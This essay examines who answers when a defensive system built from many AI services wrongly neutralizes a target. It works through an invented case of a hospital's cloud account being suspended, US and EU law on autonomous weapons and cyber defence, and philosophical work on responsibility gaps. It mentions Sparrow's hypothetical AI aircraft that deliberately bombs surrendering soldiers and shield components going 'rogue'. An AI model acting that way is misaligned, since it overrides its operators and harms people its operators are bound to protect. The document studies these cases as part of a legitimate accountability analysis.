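# Who answers when an AI defence made of many services acts and no one decided

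## What a shield made of many AI services is, and what answering for it means

An AI shield is a standing protective system that finds threats and acts against them, usually faster than a person could follow. The threat might be a missile, an order for dangerous DNA, a fraudulent payment or a hacked server. A neutralization is an act by the shield that disables, blocks, seizes or destroys its target. It is wrongful if the target was not a threat or if the system should have spared it. The shield's operator is the state, agency, firm or coalition that uses it.

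Engineers can build a shield from many narrow AI services, each with one bounded task. One service detects, another classifies, another scores, and others authorise and act. A person or firm may then lose an account or a shipment, or suffer something worse, without anyone having decided it. Nobody has built such a shield on the scale of a civilization, but every large bank and email provider runs smaller systems like it.

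### Active shields and digital immune systems

The idea dates from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler about machines that build things atom by atom. Drexler worried that some of these machines would copy themselves and spread out of control. He thought no fixed wall would hold against organised malice, so the defence would have to seek out threats. He imagined nanomachines that would work somewhat like white blood cells, and he called this defence an active shield.

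Later in the book he widened the term to cover any automated or semi-automated system that protects without threatening, and gave an example that needs no nanomachines. Sensors in orbit detect the launch of a thousand missiles, software classifies it as an attempted first strike, and the system tries to destroy the missiles. Because the system fires only at mass launches, its owner cannot use it to attack or to blockade space. Its designers could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. It would serve its builders' interests, but no general would command it from day to day. Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range in earlier wars, which was a hazard to whichever side attacked.

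A shield with no commander is appealing because people fear weapons that humans aim and can fire on a whim, and removing the whim should remove much of the fear. But removing the person who might abuse the system also removes the person who would have had to explain what it did. Drexler did offer safeguards in exchange, though they apply before any missile flies. Other nations could inspect the key designs, components and production steps, and the institutions that build shields would need checks and balances and purposes open to public scrutiny. These safeguards are a good way to find out what a system will do, but they offer much less to someone it has already hit by mistake.

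Ali Nouri (2025) proposed the same kind of defence against more immediate threats. In *To defend against malicious AI*, he argued that export controls on chips and safeguards inside AI models cannot keep up with a technology that is easy to copy. He called for a further defence, a "digital immune system" of models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it and contain the threat, "responding before humans even know something is wrong". Banks already use models that flag fraudulent transactions within milliseconds. Nouri would extend the method to power grids, hospitals, water utilities, disinformation and DNA synthesis, where a model would halt production if it found toxin genes.

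His plan for Washington covers research money, testing and validation, help for small organisations, a seat for practitioners, and protection of the defensive models against tampering. None of it covers the laboratory whose harmless order the model halts. The plan appears in an opinion article, so the omission is weak evidence of what a government would do. Still, the omission is typical of writing about shields, which focuses on whether they will work and offers less to the people affected by their mistakes.

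### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler returned to the subject in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he proposed thinking of very capable AI as a growing stock of services, rather than assuming it must arrive as a single agent with its own goals. His standard example is translation, where a system could draw on enormous knowledge of the world and still only translate text. Simpler services combine to form complex ones, and coordinating other services can itself be a service.

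Drexler applies this to defence by describing what he calls impartial, genuinely defensive security services. Their builders would run design contests between attacking and defending teams, install the winning defences with resources to spare before the threats appear, and then maintain surveillance and enforcement in the physical world. He thinks the familiar alternative, one powerful agent that takes control and optimises the future for human values, is a poor bet because people cannot agree on how to define those values, they would not trust the agent, and powerful states would move against it before it was ready. He concedes that his sketch raises questions about policing and constitutional order that he does not try to settle.

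He also draws a sensible distinction between tactical actions, where speed often matters most, and strategic planning, where quality matters more and senior people will probably choose to keep their authority. But suspending one account or intercepting one drone is tactical on almost any reading, so the acts that hurt particular people are mostly ones where pressure for speed favours letting the machine decide.

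The 1986 book describes an ancestor of the service design, a proposal called an Agora system, in which many independent programs, most of them simple and specialised, sell services to one another. It was meant for engineering design, not defence. Drexler found it attractive because a system whose parts were written by many people and ran on many machines would be robust, and hard for any group to seize and abuse.

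*Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, applies that idea to shields. It responds to two fears, that cheap technology will let a handful of people kill everyone and that a central power strong enough to stop them would become a single point of failure. The chapter proposes a shield whose components monitor one another, so that if one goes rogue the rest can gather enough force to counter it. It acknowledges that the drawbacks include "almost unimaginable surveillance levels". It also points out that a person in a chain of enforcement can refuse an order, while an automated chain has no such check unless someone takes the time to design one in. Since the Nuremberg trials, a norm has held people individually responsible for obeying illegitimate orders. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a warning system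 that had falsely detected five incoming American missiles.

The argument for many parts is therefore mainly that they protect against capture and against a single component that turns on its owners. Drexler also expects clear structure to help with oversight. But a shield can hit the wrong target without either danger being present, because all the parts can work properly and still be wrong together. Drexler pointed out in 1986 that a dozen redundant parts do no good if they share a fatal error in design.

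### A hospital loses its cloud account

Here is an invented case. A national cyber agency operates a shield over the country's cloud providers. The shield consists of five services from four suppliers:

1. The detector, from supplier A, watches network traffic and flags accounts that send data to suspicious destinations.
2. The classifier, from supplier B, compares an account's behaviour with known cases of data theft and flags a match.
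3. The scorer, from supplier C, turns the flags into a probability that the account is a threat.
4. The authoriser, from supplier D, compares that probability with a threshold of 0.85, which the agency chose, and issues an order if the probability is higher.
5. The actuator, also from supplier D, suspends the account.

One night a hospital copies its archive of scans to a new back-up site. The detector flags the account, and so does the classifier.

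Among the accounts that reach the scorer, one in a hundred is a real threat, so the odds before any flag are 1 to 99. Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 30, which means that it is thirty times as likely to appear on a threatening account as on a harmless one. (A flag that appears on 60 percent of the threats and 2 percent of the harmless accounts would have this ratio.) To update the odds, the scorer multiplies:

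(1/99) × 30 × 30 = 900/99, or about 9.1 to 1

Odds of 900 to 99 correspond to a probability of 900/999, or 0.90, which is above the threshold. So the authoriser issues its order, the actuator carries it out, and the hospital cannot reach its records.

The multiplication is correct only if the flags are independent, in the sense that, once it is settled whether an account is a threat, one flag gives no further information about the other. The full rule is that the final odds equal the prior odds, times the ratio for the detector's flag, times the ratio for the classifier's flag *given that the detector's has already appeared*. In this case both services relied on one purchased feed of hostile internet addresses, and the feed contained a stale entry. The address of the back-up site had once belonged to a criminal group. Given the detector's flag, the classifier's would have followed whether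 the hospital was under attack or not, so its ratio was 1, and the sum should have been:

(1/99) × 30 × 1 = 30/99, or about 0.30 to 1

The probability is then 30/129, or 0.23. Of every hundred accounts the shield suspends on such evidence, about seventy-seven would be mistakes, rather than the ten implied by the scorer's figure. Partial overlap can also change the result, because the classifier's flag would have to contribute a ratio of nearly 19 on top of the detector's to bring the probability above 0.85.

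Every service met its specification. Suppliers A and B had each correctly measured a ratio of 30 for their own product, and Supplier C's software multiplied the ratios it received, as promised. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the ratios were independent. Months earlier, a committee at the agency had settled on 0.85 with no hospital in mind. A good engineer looking at the whole system might well have noticed the shared feed, but the case requires only that nobody had that job. Having the components check each other for a rogue part would not obviously have helped either, since all five were working correctly.

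### What answering for it can mean

The question "Who is responsible?" is too blunt here because "responsible" has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four relations that the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" can describe: A may have caused O, may have had role-based duties connected with O, may be legally liable for O, or may be morally responsible for it. They adapt the scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and apply it to a fatal collision between an autonomous ship and a crewed one.

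Porter and colleagues use a deliberately broad test for causation. Something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the hospital's case, nearly everything passes this test. If either flag had been missing, the score would have stayed at 0.23, so both flags were causes. So were the stale entry, the threshold and the hospital's decision to move its archive that night, though no reasonable person would blame the hospital for that decision. They say a causal link is normally necessary for liability or moral responsibility (they allow that vicarious liability, such as an employer's for an employee, complicates this), but is never sufficient. People who forget this tend to blame whoever was closest to the harm, typically a human operator with little control over the system, which Porter and colleagues call scapegoating.

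They also hold that AI systems can be causes but can't be liable or morally responsible, and they present this as the standard view in both law and philosophy. If they are right, none of the five services can be held to account, which leaves the agency, the four suppliers, the firm that sold the feed, and the people who work for them.

Accountability is different again because it needs a second party. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens (2005) notes in *Public Accountability* that the actor can be an agency as well as a person, and that the forum can range from a particular official to the general public. A company that publishes a thorough report on an error has been transparent,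 but it has not been accountable in this sense if readers can neither question the company nor do anything about the error.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that most of the work of accountability happens after the event. It quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says this work includes establishing the facts and deciding what caused the event before anyone applies a standard or a sanction. This order is awkward for a shield, because a parliamentary committee that cannot find out about the shared feed will have very little to judge, however strong its powers.

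Porter and colleagues use "accountability" for one side of moral responsibility, being open to moral sanction, which is closer to what most people call blame. Blame should be kept separate from having to give an account, since a minister can have to account for a department's error without having been at fault. The table shows one way the hospital's case could turn out.

| Relation | What it is | Where it might fall |
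|---|---|---|
| Authority | The right, legal or moral, to order or carry out a neutralization | The agency, if a statute grants it the power |
| Accountability | The duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences | The agency's director, before a parliamentary committee |
| Liability | The legal duty to pay for or repair a harm | Supplier C, if it signed an indemnity |
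| Blame | Moral fault that others can fairly hold against someone | An engineer who knew about the shared feed and kept quiet, if there was one |
| Forward-looking duty | An obligation, usually attached to a role, to prevent the next error | Whoever maintains the scorer now |

This distribution is coherent, and a lawyer would probably find it unremarkable. But an answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. For example, Supplier C could pay the hospital in full while the scorer kept multiplying dependent flags. Or the director could resign and the hospital might still get no money.

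### Many hands

The blame row is the doubtful one, since there may have been no such engineer. This difficulty is usually called the problem of many hands. *Is the trust problem with AI actually the so-called “Problem-of-Many-Hands”?*, an abstract for a talk, credits the phrase to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who was writing about public officials in 1980. Thompson observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome.

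Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996. She listed four barriers to accountability in a computerised society: many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Her account of many hands is more exact than Thompson's. *Is the trust problem with AI actually the so-called “Problem-of-Many-Hands”?* quotes her observation that the most salient and immediate causes of a mishap often do not coincide with the place where people made the decisions. In the hospital, likewise, the actuator was the immediate cause of the trouble, but no one decided anything there. A committee had chosen the threshold, two suppliers had chosen the same feed, and a contract had left out independence. Each of these decisions was reasonable enough by itself.

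In 2015, Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors defined the problem more strictly, as one that occurs when a group is responsible for an outcome but no member of the group can be held responsible for it. This separates two situations that are easily confused. In one, somebody was at fault but investigators cannot find out who. In the other, investigators have all the facts and still cannot hold any individual responsible. Better logs could help only in the first situation.

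Whether the hospital's case meets the strict definition depends on details not yet given. If the agency had a safety engineer whose job included checking for shared inputs, and who skipped the check, this is ordinary negligence by the engineer, and the many other people involved are bystanders. If no one's job included the check, the agency arguably ought to have created that job, and then the group may be responsible although none of its members is. This assumes that a group can be responsible in a way its members are not, which philosophers dispute. Porter and colleagues accept institutions as moral agents only in a weak sense, in which an institution's agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. On a view like theirs, it is hard to see how an institution could have a responsibility that none of its members shares. Others would deny that the group is responsible either and conclude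 that there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should answer although no one meets the conditions for blame.

The hospital's own lawyer would probably start instead by asking who had the right to order this account cut off, when the agency had approved a threshold and some contracts but never this act. The next question is who must answer for the act, and to whom, and whether the party that explains it is also the one that pays. The last question is what follows from dividing accountability for the shield among an agency and several firms. The division may make the shield's errors harder to reverse and their causes harder to remove. It may also weaken the shield's legitimacy, meaning its right to act on other people's behalf. The shield could lack that right even if most of those people believed otherwise.

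## Who has the authority to order a neutralization

Depending on who operates the shield, the hospital's lawyer would look for a statute, an order or a contract clause that allowed someone to cut this account off. A state under attack is allowed to do things to a foreign server that its police would need a warrant to do and that a private firm is mostly forbidden to do.

### Armed forces

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", and customary law requires the response to be necessary and proportionate. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. A salvo of missiles clearly qualifies. The theft of a hospital's scans is a crime, and perhaps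 a breach of sovereignty if a foreign state is behind it, but few lawyers would call it an armed attack.

The UN Charter gives the right of self-defence to the state but does not specify which officer may exercise it. Armed forces settle that with rules of engagement, which are orders about when and against what a unit may use force. These rules can be stricter than the law but not looser. The US standing rules also oblige a commander to defend the unit against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one, which assumes a person is there to judge the situation.

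Some weapons do that reading automatically. The main US policy on them is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if an operator only has to switch it on, after which it can pick its own targets and attack them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

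The directive doesn't require a human to approve each shot, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the 2012 policy. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs US lawmakers, this means a human assesses the surroundings and decides how, when, where and why to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. So a commander's authorisation covers a deployment and whatever the weapon does within it.

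Under the directive, new autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. But it exempts supervised systems that protect a ship or base from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These systems are the closest thing the armed forces have to a shield. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, does not bind the CIA. It would not apply even if the Pentagon ran the shield that suspended the hospital's account.

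The directive may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite, particularly one that left commanders and operators less room for judgement. No new text appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the law requires the secretary to describe any change to Congress's defence committees within 30 days. That duty does not extend to the public, so an unpublished revision could exist. A similar duty covers waivers of the directive, according to AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

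NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". A classifier isn't an individual, so under this definition it can't be part of the chain, only a tool that someone in the chain uses. Whatever it does has to rest on a person's authority.

That works well enough when one officer launches one missile at one ship. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a harder example, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The formation the commander approved as a target no longer exists, and the question is whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. The article concludes that the chain of human judgement has arguably broken, and that it is unclear whether the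 commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike that followed.

The same article warns that autonomy may come to reside in a network of connected platforms, which would make rules written for "the weapon system" harder to apply. A scoring service two agencies away from the missile isn't a weapon in any ordinary sense. The House version of the 2026 defence bill would address part of this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions to use force. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the path to final passage as uncertain.

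Military doctrine is moving the other way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, found that the Pentagon had revised its targeting principles in April 2026 to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, because the doctrine concerns the future and the official described the present. But the directive does not require the Pentagon to keep a human in the loop for those decisions.

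Congress can also grant a narrow power to neutralize that specifies the act, the threat and the people who may respond, as it has for drones. Under section 130i of title 10 of the US Code, the defence secretary may authorise personnel to jam, seize or destroy a drone that threatens certain military sites. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a Pentagon memo of September 2026 that leaves this power unchanged but tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay. Under the memo, anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If approving a request needs no such explanation, the memo makes refusing more work than approving.

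The European Union's AI Act of 2024 largely does not cover this area. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. If the police or a bank's fraud team also use the same scoring service, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion removes the Act's rules but does not authorize anyone to order a neutralization, so that authority must still come from national law.

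### Police and courts

Police who want to access other people's computers generally need a judge's approval. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a single magistrate judge to issue a warrant for remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts.

The FBI relied on this kind of warrant in April 2021. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return. Many owners cleaned up their servers, but hundreds of servers in the United States remained infected. A federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to copy the remaining shells as evidence and remove them. Agents sent a command through each shell that made the server delete it. The owners had not consented, and the FBI tried to notify them afterwards. The agents did not patch the flaws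 or search for other malware.

Here it is easy to tell who authorised the act, because a judge approved a particular operation on particular machines before it began. The case was also easy to decide, because a web shell at a known location is nearly conclusive evidence of a break-in and deleting it does the owner almost no harm. Suspending a whole account based on a probability is a much bigger step, and it may have to happen at three in the morning while an attacker is copying out data, when there isn't time to prepare a warrant application.

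Agencies can add their own rules. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures or civil penalties. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that in September 2026 the department gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in the policy, including that prohibition, provided the officer records the reasons and stays within the law. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." His claim seems a little too strong, because a waiver cannot remove the constitutional limits on searches and seizures. But those limits applied even without the prohibition, so it now adds much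 less than it appears to.

### Private defenders

Private firms own most of the networks that a shield would protect, but they have the least authority to act outside them. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to damage it deliberately by sending it code. The Act exempts the lawfully authorised work of police and intelligence agencies, but not victims who want to retaliate. A company that traces its stolen files to a stranger's server therefore can't legally break in and delete them. This restriction makes sense because the server often belongs to another victim.

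The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits a private firm to operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent. The term covers anything that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat, except measures that destroy, disable or substantially harm systems or data belonging to others who haven't consented. The Act clearly allows a firm to block traffic at its own boundary but not to wipe the attacker's machine.

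The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Firms can't rely on it after that date unless Congress renews it again. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, but a strategy can't amend a criminal statute, so a firm still needs consent or a court order to act beyond its own systems.

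### Microsoft and No-IP

In 2014 Microsoft got a court order in a case involving No-IP, a service that gives a fixed internet name to a computer whose numerical address keeps changing. People use such names to reach home cameras and small servers, and criminals were using them to stay in contact with infected machines. Microsoft had identified more than 18,000 malicious names under No-IP's domains. That June it sued Vitalwerks, the Nevada company that runs No-IP, in a federal court in Nevada, along with two men it accused of creating and spreading malware.

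On 26 June the court, which had heard only Microsoft's side, issued a temporary restraining order that gave Microsoft control of more than twenty No-IP domains. The registries, which keep the master records, had to direct all queries for those domains to Microsoft's servers. Microsoft planned to block traffic to the malicious names and let all other traffic through.

The switch took place on 30 June, but the filter failed, and Microsoft's servers did not respond properly to queries for many of the legitimate names. No-IP estimated that four million names went offline, more than two hundred for every malicious one, affecting 1.8 million customers. Microsoft blamed the outage on a technical error and announced the next day that it had restored service, which No-IP disputed. No-IP also complained that Microsoft had never contacted it about the malicious names before going to court.

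Microsoft returned the domains within days, and on 9 July the companies announced a settlement. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved with the malware and expressed regret to the customers who had lost service. The companies did not disclose any financial terms.

The court authorised the transfer of the domains, the registries carried it out, and Microsoft ran the filter, but nobody authorised an outage for 1.8 million people. The order was lawful on its face, but the judge had to rely on a prediction about the filter, and no opponent was present to question it. Microsoft answered to No-IP, which was a party to the case and had a lawyer, while the customers received a public expression of regret. The security that federal rules require from someone seeking such an order would not have helped the customers directly, because it protects only the parties to the case.

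The list of malicious names may well have been accurate, so the failure had little to do with whether the threat was real. A court can check whether there is good reason to act against a list of targets, but it is much less able to check whether the systems carrying out the action will affect only those targets.

### Whether a right to defend can pass to a process

A statute or a court order can permit something that is still wrong, so the operator also needs a moral right to act. Most people accept that a bystander may use force to stop an unjust attack on a stranger. The defender must use the least harmful means that would work (necessity), and the harm done must not be excessive compared with the harm prevented (proportionality). A defender who has good evidence of an attack but turns out to be wrong may be blameless. Even so, the person harmed was no threat and did nothing to lose the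 right not to be harmed.

A threshold like the one in the hospital's case contains a judgement about proportion, although it looks like a technical setting. Let *H* be the harm of suspending a harmless account, *B* the harm prevented by suspending a real threat, and *p* the probability that the account is a threat. On a simple reckoning of expected harm, suspension is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

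A threshold of 0.85 is right when *H* is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times *B*. But if locking a hospital out of its records at night is twenty times as bad as letting one theft go ahead, the threshold should be 20/21, or about 0.95, and the account should have stayed open even if the scorer's figure of 0.90 had been correct. This calculation favours the shield because it gives equal weight to the harm the shield does and the harm it prevents, and many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

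Choosing a threshold therefore partly means deciding whose losses matter and how much. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) make the related point that when AI products are tested, evaluators should identify the risks, but democratic governance should weigh them against the benefits.

In one sense, people can hand this judgement to a process that no one directs case by case, as they constantly do with other decisions. An office owner who installs sprinklers makes one decision about every future fire. The owner is acting through the sprinklers, and nobody thinks the owner has delegated authority to them. The Pentagon's directive treats the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon in much the same way.

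Drexler's orbital shield is probably the best case for this view. A thousand missiles launched at once would almost always be a first strike, so a decision made years earlier would match the one a sensible person would make at the time.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the authority to initiate lethal force cannot legitimately pass to an automated process, because someone has to consider whether killing is justified in the particular situation. The argument is weaker for small, reversible harms, and hardly anyone wants a person to deliberate over each spam message. But part of it still applies when no one's life is in danger, because necessity and proportionality depend on the particular case. A decision made in advance can meet those requirements only if the cases it covers are alike in the ways that matter. That is true of mass missile launches but not of cloud accounts,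 since one may belong to a hospital and another to a hobby group.

Decisions made in advance also go out of date, so someone has to keep checking that they still fit. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each working on a Pentagon AI project, and three did not know whether their project would have continuous monitoring after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, an operator who relies on a standing decision without a plan to monitor it is assuming that nothing important will change.

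Delegation can move an authority down the chain but can't create one. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo about a planned command under which, if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The word "available" limits him to authorities that already exist. Similarly, a cyber agency that hires four suppliers can't give them authority it doesn't have.

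### Where the hospital's chain breaks

Suppose a statute lets the agency suspend any account it reasonably believes is involved in data theft. The agency's committee sets the threshold for suspension, and Supplier D's software applies it. Up to this point, the chain of authority is sound, at least in law.

The chain of authority breaks between the scorer and the authoriser. The committee had approved action against accounts with a *probability* above 0.85, but the authoriser received a *score* of 0.90 for the hospital's account, whose probability, on the evidence, was 0.23. The order to suspend the account therefore went beyond anything a person had approved.

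The agency might reply that the committee approved suspending anything that scored above 0.85, even if the score was wrong. The suspension would then fall within the committee's approval, but it would still not meet the statute's requirement of a reasonable belief. Nobody at the agency had any belief about this account, because nobody knew it had come up for suspension.

Australia's Full Federal Court faced a version of this problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer had relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to release him from the interest on a tax debt. The court held by two to one that the tax office had made no decision, because no one had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Similar reasoning would help the hospital argue that the agency never properly used its power, but it could also leave the hospital with no decision to challenge.

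Under English law, a public body with discretion may adopt a general policy, but it must stay willing to hear why a particular case should be an exception. A procedure that only compares a value with 0.85 provides no way to consider such reasons.

Without a statute, the agency would have to rely on the cloud provider's rights over its own systems. Under a law like the American Act of 2015, the provider could block suspicious traffic, but making the hospital's records unusable would be harder to defend as a "defensive measure" unless the hospital had agreed to it. The best authority for the shutdown might then be a suspension clause in the provider's standard terms, which someone in the hospital's purchasing department had accepted.

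The moral case for suspending the account is even weaker. Suspension would have been unnecessary even if the threat had been real, because blocking the one suspicious address would have stopped the transfer and left the doctors with their records. But the actuator could only suspend accounts, and nobody was responsible for considering whether a milder measure would be enough.

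## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

The agency might admit that it had no authority to cut off this hospital but deny that anyone deserves blame, because everyone acted in good faith and nobody on duty that night knew a mistake was happening. Several philosophers think such a claim can be true, and will be true more often as machines take over more decisions.

### Machines that their makers cannot predict

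The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. If the machine does what the manual describes, its user is responsible for the result; otherwise, its maker is.

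A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there, and the programmer can point out that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. Systems cannot learn by trial and error without making errors, so their makers must permit some. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional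 ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it may be the more important one. A haulage firm that knows one in fifty of its lorries has bad brakes can't excuse a crash by saying it didn't know which lorry would fail. Matthias says that statistics about a machine's performance don't guarantee against errors, and so don't usefully answer the question of responsibility. Such statistics don't show that the maker could have prevented a particular error, but they can show that the maker knowingly ran the risk, and people ordinarily blame one another for knowingly running unreasonable risks.

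His argument also applies only weakly to the hospital's shield, because none of the five services learned anything while in use, and an engineer who knew about the shared feed could have worked out its effect by hand. The argument would apply better if supplier B's classifier retrained itself every night on the day's traffic.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war, where he thinks a responsibility gap is intolerable. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has made no targeting error and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds no one suitable to charge when the machine does it. The designers built the system to make its own choices, the officer who sent it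 could not control them, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concedes that an army could insist on holding the officer responsible, but only by sometimes blaming officers for things they did not control (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

Sparrow thinks an army owes it to the people it kills that someone at least accepts responsibility for their deaths. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to hold responsible, not to the accidents that happen in every war. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that the picture of the machine in *Killer Robots* is incoherent, because a machine that really makes a decision should bear responsibility for it, and one that doesn't is carrying out decisions made by people. This seems right about a shield made of narrow services, since a classifier has no reasons of its own for wanting a hospital offline.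 Sparrow's worry would return if an operator replaced the authoriser with a general agent that formed its own plans.

### Gaps that do not need a learning machine

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that this debate has dwelt on blame and on learning machines. They distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* opens when people cause an avoidable harm and each has a legitimate excuse. Their example is a car crash that involves a driver, a manufacturer, two software firms, a regulator and data from other drivers, none of whom could have predicted or prevented it alone.
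- A *moral accountability gap* opens when people cannot explain their actions to one another, like a doctor who can't tell a patient why the software produced its diagnosis.
- A *public accountability gap* opens when public bodies cannot explain themselves to a public forum. Discretion that once belonged to case workers, who met the citizens they dealt with, has moved to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms.
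- An *active responsibility gap* concerns duties to prevent harm. Engineers, managers or users may not realise that they have such a duty, or may lack the skill or the motivation to fulfil it.

The hospital's case could involve all four responsibility gaps, but the active one caused the harm. It is also the easiest to close, because the agency can make someone responsible for checking shared inputs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and tolerable. They worry about systematic ones, which would weaken the incentive to take care, make victims less likely to be compensated, and tempt the public to look for a scapegoat.

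There can also be no one to blame for an outcome when no machine is involved. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) hold people responsible for an outcome if they are capable of acting on intentions, their conduct contributed to it, and they could have done something less likely to contribute. A responsibility void is an outcome, or a feature of one, for which nobody meets these conditions. In their simplest example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, each friend picks one, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for going where they went, but neither is responsible for the failed meeting, because neither had a choice that would have made it less likely.

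Suppliers A and B were in nearly the same position as the friends, except that they needed to make different choices. If two equally good feeds were on sale and neither supplier knew which one the other had bought, the chance of a clash was one half whatever either did. But unlike the friends, who couldn't telephone each other, the suppliers could have disclosed their sources, and the agency could have asked. There is a responsibility void only if no one had a reasonable way to find out which feed each supplier had bought.

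A second example, adapted here to a shield, comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three officers agree to suspend an account if the traffic is abnormal, the destination is hostile and no milder measure would work. Each officer doubts a different condition and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, and the panel suspends the account although all three members think it should not. Pettit concluded that no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, called conclusions of this kind "too quick". According to Duijf and Van De Putte, they later argued that the void disappears if members may vote untruthfully, since any of them could have voted no on every condition. That reply is weaker for a chain of services, because each supplier sees only its own question and a classifier that falsified its output to steer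 the final result would be defective.

The main result in *Voids or Fragmentation* is that, for a large class of decision procedures in which no single person can force any outcome they like, the designer can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In the hospital's case, the agency might answer for the threshold and supplier C for the multiplication. That is better than a void, but it could leave the hospital with nobody who answers for the lockout as a whole. The idealised model assumes that everyone has the relevant knowledge, and it considers only individuals, not groups.

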